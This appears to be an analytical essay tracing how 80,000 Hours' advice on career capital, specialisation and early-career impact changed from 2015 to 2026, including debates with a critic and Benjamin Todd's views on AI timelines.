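The critic thought the movement had "overfit" to whatever jobs it considered important at the time, like a statistical model that matches old data too closely to predict new data. The movement had first said it was short of money, then talent, then particular skills. Politics was a recommended path by 2019 but hadn't been a few years earlier. He argued that if people in the movement had given more weight to ordinary career advice five years before, more of them would have had general career capital and more would already have been in politics. He admitted that this caution would also have had drawbacks, and had no strong view on whether the benefits would have outweighed them.

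The staff member's best counterexample was Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, a think tank that studies security and emerging technology. The critic had cited Matheny's network and credentials as evidence that people need more than skills. The staff member agreed, but said his network and credentials were so valuable because they were in national security, intelligence and technology policy. Management consulting or corporate law would also have given him an impressive network, but not one that would have let him found CSET. She suggested asking which of two jobs would put a person further along a priority path after 5–10 years. In 80,000 Hours' experience, the answer was more often the job that built field-specific capital.

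Matheny's career supports both of them. A network in national security is specialised, but a graduate doesn't usually get one by joining an EA organisation. How specialised career capital should be and whether to build it inside the movement are separate questions, and much of the exchange treated them as one. Matheny is also an example chosen with hindsight, since people who specialised in something that later mattered less aren't cited in arguments about careers.

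80,000 Hours describes a less flattering case on its mistakes page. In early 2018, key people in AI safety told it that a future researcher should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so PhD programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours settled on the top ten in its career review, but was still unsure. Some people it had advised in 2017 were therefore already in graduate school, following recommendations it no longer fully held. It was reassured that machine learning is also good preparation for AI policy, engineering and earning to give. This is a better answer to the critic than Matheny's case, because it doesn't depend on the original bet turning out well.

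In a May 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd recalled that he and his colleagues had made a small call to action around 2015 or 2016, saying it was a good time to start working on AI. He said many people who acted on it are now senior in nonprofits, safety teams and governments. Todd himself kept building the effective altruism community, partly for flexibility, since its members could switch problems if priorities changed. He now almost wishes he had followed the advice.

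### Whether early impact matters

The critic also thought that work in the first few years of a career is usually worth much less than later work. His guess, which he called very uninformed, was that a new graduate takes six months to two years to become a net benefit to an employer, after counting salary and supervision. He thought someone who built experience elsewhere first might plausibly be more than ten times as valuable in many cases, though he was very uncertain about this too. He was therefore not persuaded by 80,000 Hours' 2017 point that good career capital often comes with immediate impact, and he also doubted its argument from urgency.

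The staff member didn't dispute the critic's figures. She worried that readers would stop applying to EA organisations or turn down offers, even though applying takes little effort and organisations such as GiveWell occasionally hire people within two years of graduating. The critic replied that an employer's belief that its own work is important isn't strong evidence that it is.

A more serious challenge comes from AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people at most work. If the most important years are the next five, a graduate can't count on having decades to use her training. In 2020, Todd did not think this changed much. In *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), he thought that people who expect the decisive period to last a few decades should still build career capital, and that urgency would matter mainly to someone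 undecided about a master's or a PhD. He thought it would make a big difference only if the window was around a decade or less.

By 2026, Todd was taking very short windows seriously. He told Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him on 7 May, that forecasters with some of the best records on AI saw about a 10% chance of AI research being automated that year. Jack Clark of Anthropic had put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Todd described three scenarios:

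- In the short one, companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and general-purpose AI that can do most jobs follows by about 2030.
- In the medium one, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay an automated researcher until the early 2030s.
- In the long one, the current approach runs out and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

Some people argue for acting as if the short scenario is true. The world would be least prepared for it, so each person's work would matter more, and anyone who turned out to be wrong could change plans later. But Todd pointed out to 80,000 Hours that a student who has just started college might not graduate before 2029. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He concluded that younger people should often plan for the medium scenario, while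 established people, who have less to gain from more training, can focus on the short one.

Todd said the best year to aim for is when a person's rising ability to help crosses the falling leverage of work on AI. This isn't quite right, because where the curves cross depends on the units. The comparison should use ability multiplied by leverage, which grows as long as ability rises fast enough to offset the fall in leverage. A tenfold gain in ability over ten years is about 26% a year, enough to offset a fall in leverage of up to about 21% a year. A 20% chance each year that advanced AI would arrive and close the window would alone cancel almost the whole gain. A hundredfold gain over the same ten years could offset a fall of about 37% a year. The critic's "ten times" is therefore a strong argument for waiting if the window is likely to stay open for decades, but not if it may close within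 five years.

Training can be worthwhile even on a short horizon. In the 2026 career guide, 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone with five useful years left who spends one of them becoming 30% more productive. The other four are then worth 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 ordinary years, slightly more than five. To break even, a year of training must raise productivity by 25% if five years remain, 50% if three remain, and about 3.4% if thirty remain. This calculation overstates the benefit of training because it assumes that a job would have taught the person nothing. It also treats every year as equally important, whereas Todd expects the most consequential moments to come when companies deploy truly advanced AI or governments sign key treaties. If he is right, being in a good position by then matters more than starting at once.

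Todd supports the calculation by noting that college graduates earn about 50% more than people who stopped at high school. That comparison doesn't fit well, because a degree takes about four years and would leave only one of the five to use it. His notes include a closer match, the economist Bryan Caplan's finding that the final year of college raises earnings by roughly 30%, while the first three add only about 6% each. But Caplan thinks this suggests employers pay more for the degree itself than for what students learn that year, so the degree may get a graduate hired without making her 30% better at the job.

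The best time to start also depends on the type of work. 80,000 Hours notes that people who spread ideas or build movements get compounding returns, which is a reason for them to start early. For research on keeping advanced AI under control, the total amount done before such AI exists matters most. In global health, the best opportunities disappear slowly enough that ten years of preparation could still be worthwhile. The critic's claim remains a good guide for most new graduates, but it's much weaker for an experienced engineer who could join an AI safety team this year.

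### When many people follow the same advice

The critic's last objection was about the community more than the arguments. He had noticed that when people accused 80,000 Hours of misleading them, it often pointed to earlier work in which it had said the right thing. He took no position on whether it had. He argued that accurate articles aren't enough when the people giving out money and advice work at EA organisations and young people want to belong to the same circle. Each organisation also has a reason to encourage as many applications as possible, and the large number of applicants makes the jobs look even more desirable. He had himself believed that getting into AI safety would be easy, but he couldn't recall reading this on 80,000 Hours' site and had mostly picked it up from other students.

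Another commenter had asked about ten people for advice on working in AI strategy. Those at the centre of the movement seemed to favour jobs at its organisations, though few said so outright. The staff member thought it was hard to give everyone an accurate impression because people start with such different expectations. She had met people who expected AI safety to be easy to enter and then struggled, and others who thought there was no point in trying but excelled once someone pushed them.

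Two later entries on the mistakes page suggest that the critic was right to worry, although 80,000 Hours doesn't connect either with career capital. In its 2019 review, 80,000 Hours said it had not made clear enough that there are high-impact jobs outside EA organisations. The year before, it had noticed that people were focusing too much on the few jobs inside them and had published a post saying so, but one post wasn't enough. It then recorded podcast episodes on the subject and expanded its job board, almost entirely with jobs outside EA organisations.

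The 2020 entry concerns the impression 80,000 Hours gave, from about 2017 to 2019, that it cared about AI to the exclusion of other promising ways to improve the long-run future. In early 2020, Brenton Mayer, a staff member, informally polled several highly engaged people and compared their answers with his colleagues' views. Those polled thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers two to five times more highly, relative to its other longtermist priorities, than it did. They also thought it wanted about twice as much of the movement's labour to go into AI as it did.

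The poll was small, and highly engaged readers aren't typical, but they are the most likely to change their careers because of what they think 80,000 Hours believes. 80,000 Hours decided against the obvious remedy, a post saying that most people in the movement should not work on AI, because a similar post about earning to give had once made a much stronger impression than intended. It published broader lists of problems and careers instead. By July 2022, it thought its recent content had probably underemphasised AI.

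In 2017, 80,000 Hours worried that readers were heading for consulting when they could have gone directly into a priority path. In 2023, when it launched a series of articles on useful skills, it said many readers were underrating career capital and choosing jobs for their immediate impact. This is what one would expect if readers had overcorrected, though 80,000 Hours didn't say that its own correction had caused the new problem, and the two groups of readers may not have overlapped much.

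### From specialising to getting good at something

Less than a year after the 2019 article on consulting, Todd told Koehler and colleagues that he was still unsure whether people should generally prefer field-specific or transferable capital. The conversation was informal and didn't represent official positions. 80,000 Hours should tell people to enter its priority paths if field-specific capital is better, or to become very good at something generally useful if transferable capital is better.

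He thought the answer depended partly on "cause X", a new problem that might turn out to be more pressing than today's priorities. Suppose field-specific capital makes a person twice as useful on current problems as transferable capital would, and there is a 50% chance that cause X appears. A specialist who stays in her field achieves 2 either way. A generalist achieves 1 if nothing changes, but if cause X appears and is, say, four times as pressing, she achieves 4. Cause X would have to be more than three times as pressing as current problems for the generalist to do better on average. If the chance were only 20%, it would have to be more than six times as pressing. The mere possibility of new priorities therefore seems a weak argument against specialising, although these numbers are invented.

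Todd leaned towards specialising, at least for the movement as a whole, because 10,000 experts in different fields seemed more useful to him than 10,000 McKinsey consultants. But he told Koehler and colleagues that 80,000 Hours should perhaps put a bit more emphasis on transferable capital. He said that someone who needs both transferable and field-specific capital should build the transferable kind first, since she can still switch later. His favourite examples were now civil servants and journalists, who learn a particular kind of work but can apply it to many different problems.

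In a 2021 article, 80,000 Hours turned this into a rule that specialising is often worth the downsides, especially for people who keep some backup options. But those who are early in their careers, or very uncertain about which long-term path suits them, may do better to build transferable capital first and specialise later. Their best option might be one they haven't thought of yet. This qualification covers most people who read career advice at university, so the rule departed less from the original guide than it seems to.

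Two years later, 80,000 Hours' *What you should know about our updated career guide* (2023) shifted the emphasis to skills, advising readers to "get good at something useful". It recommended choosing a valuable skill that suits them and preparing specific backup plans, instead of relying on their experience being generally transferable. 80,000 Hours still preferred more transferability, all else being equal. The guide itself told people to focus more on transferable capital early on, but added that the most impactful jobs often require field-specific capital, which is probably worth building at some point.

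The 2023 chapter on career capital described Chantelle, who went straight from university to a nonprofit working to prevent pandemics. The team was so small that she struggled to find time to develop her skills, and she burned out within months. She then went to graduate school, where she was much happier and felt she was learning more. Her nonprofit worked on one of 80,000 Hours' top problems, but a job in the right field won't build much career capital if nobody there has time to train new recruits. Her case is therefore a useful counterweight to the 2019 comparison with consulting.

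The 2026 chapter opens with Kate, who also joined a nonprofit after university and soon found she couldn't advance any further. 80,000 Hours reports that she went back into business for several years and now believes starting there would have got her further. It adds that nonprofit leaders often recommend training elsewhere first, which MacAskill had also reported in 2015. Kate is only one case, and she can't know how the other path would have gone. But opening with her story is a change for 80,000 Hours, which used to warn readers about too much corporate preparation.

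Todd also warns about the opposite mistake. He describes Lauren Kuhns, who went from a psychology master's in Amsterdam into a PhD despite her doubts. She left academia as soon as she finished, then found that the PhD wasn't especially helpful for the jobs she wanted. 80,000 Hours calls such prestigious detours "an expensive form of procrastination", and suggests asking whether a job would still appeal if you could never tell anyone you had done it. It advises readers who know where they want to go to ask people a few steps ahead what would get them there fastest, and those who don't know to go wherever they will learn most quickly, even if it isn't clear where the job leads. The section comparing transferable and specialist capital no longer appears.

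80,000 Hours has partly returned to its original advice. It again tells most new graduates to put career capital before impact, with an exception for people who expect AI to change everything within a few years. It no longer treats transferability as the main aim, and its advice to people who have already chosen a field is much the same as in 2019. Its advice to undecided people is closer to what it was in 2017, except that it now recommends working with a good mentor or at a fast-growing organisation ahead of joining a consultancy.

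Todd's advice to people who can't get into AI safety moves further back towards transferable career capital. He told 80,000 Hours that the jobs are very competitive, and that people who get no offers should spend a year or two learning a useful skill in a startup, in government or even while working on a different problem. He also said that many organisations are short of people who can manage staff, hire and do the accounts, and that anyone who has worked in business might have those skills. In 2019, 80,000 Hours had been more doubtful about how well operations experience from consulting would carry over to small nonprofits. Todd now thinks that learning quickly and being willing to change path will become more valuable as AI speeds up change, which is close to his original reason for building transferable capital.
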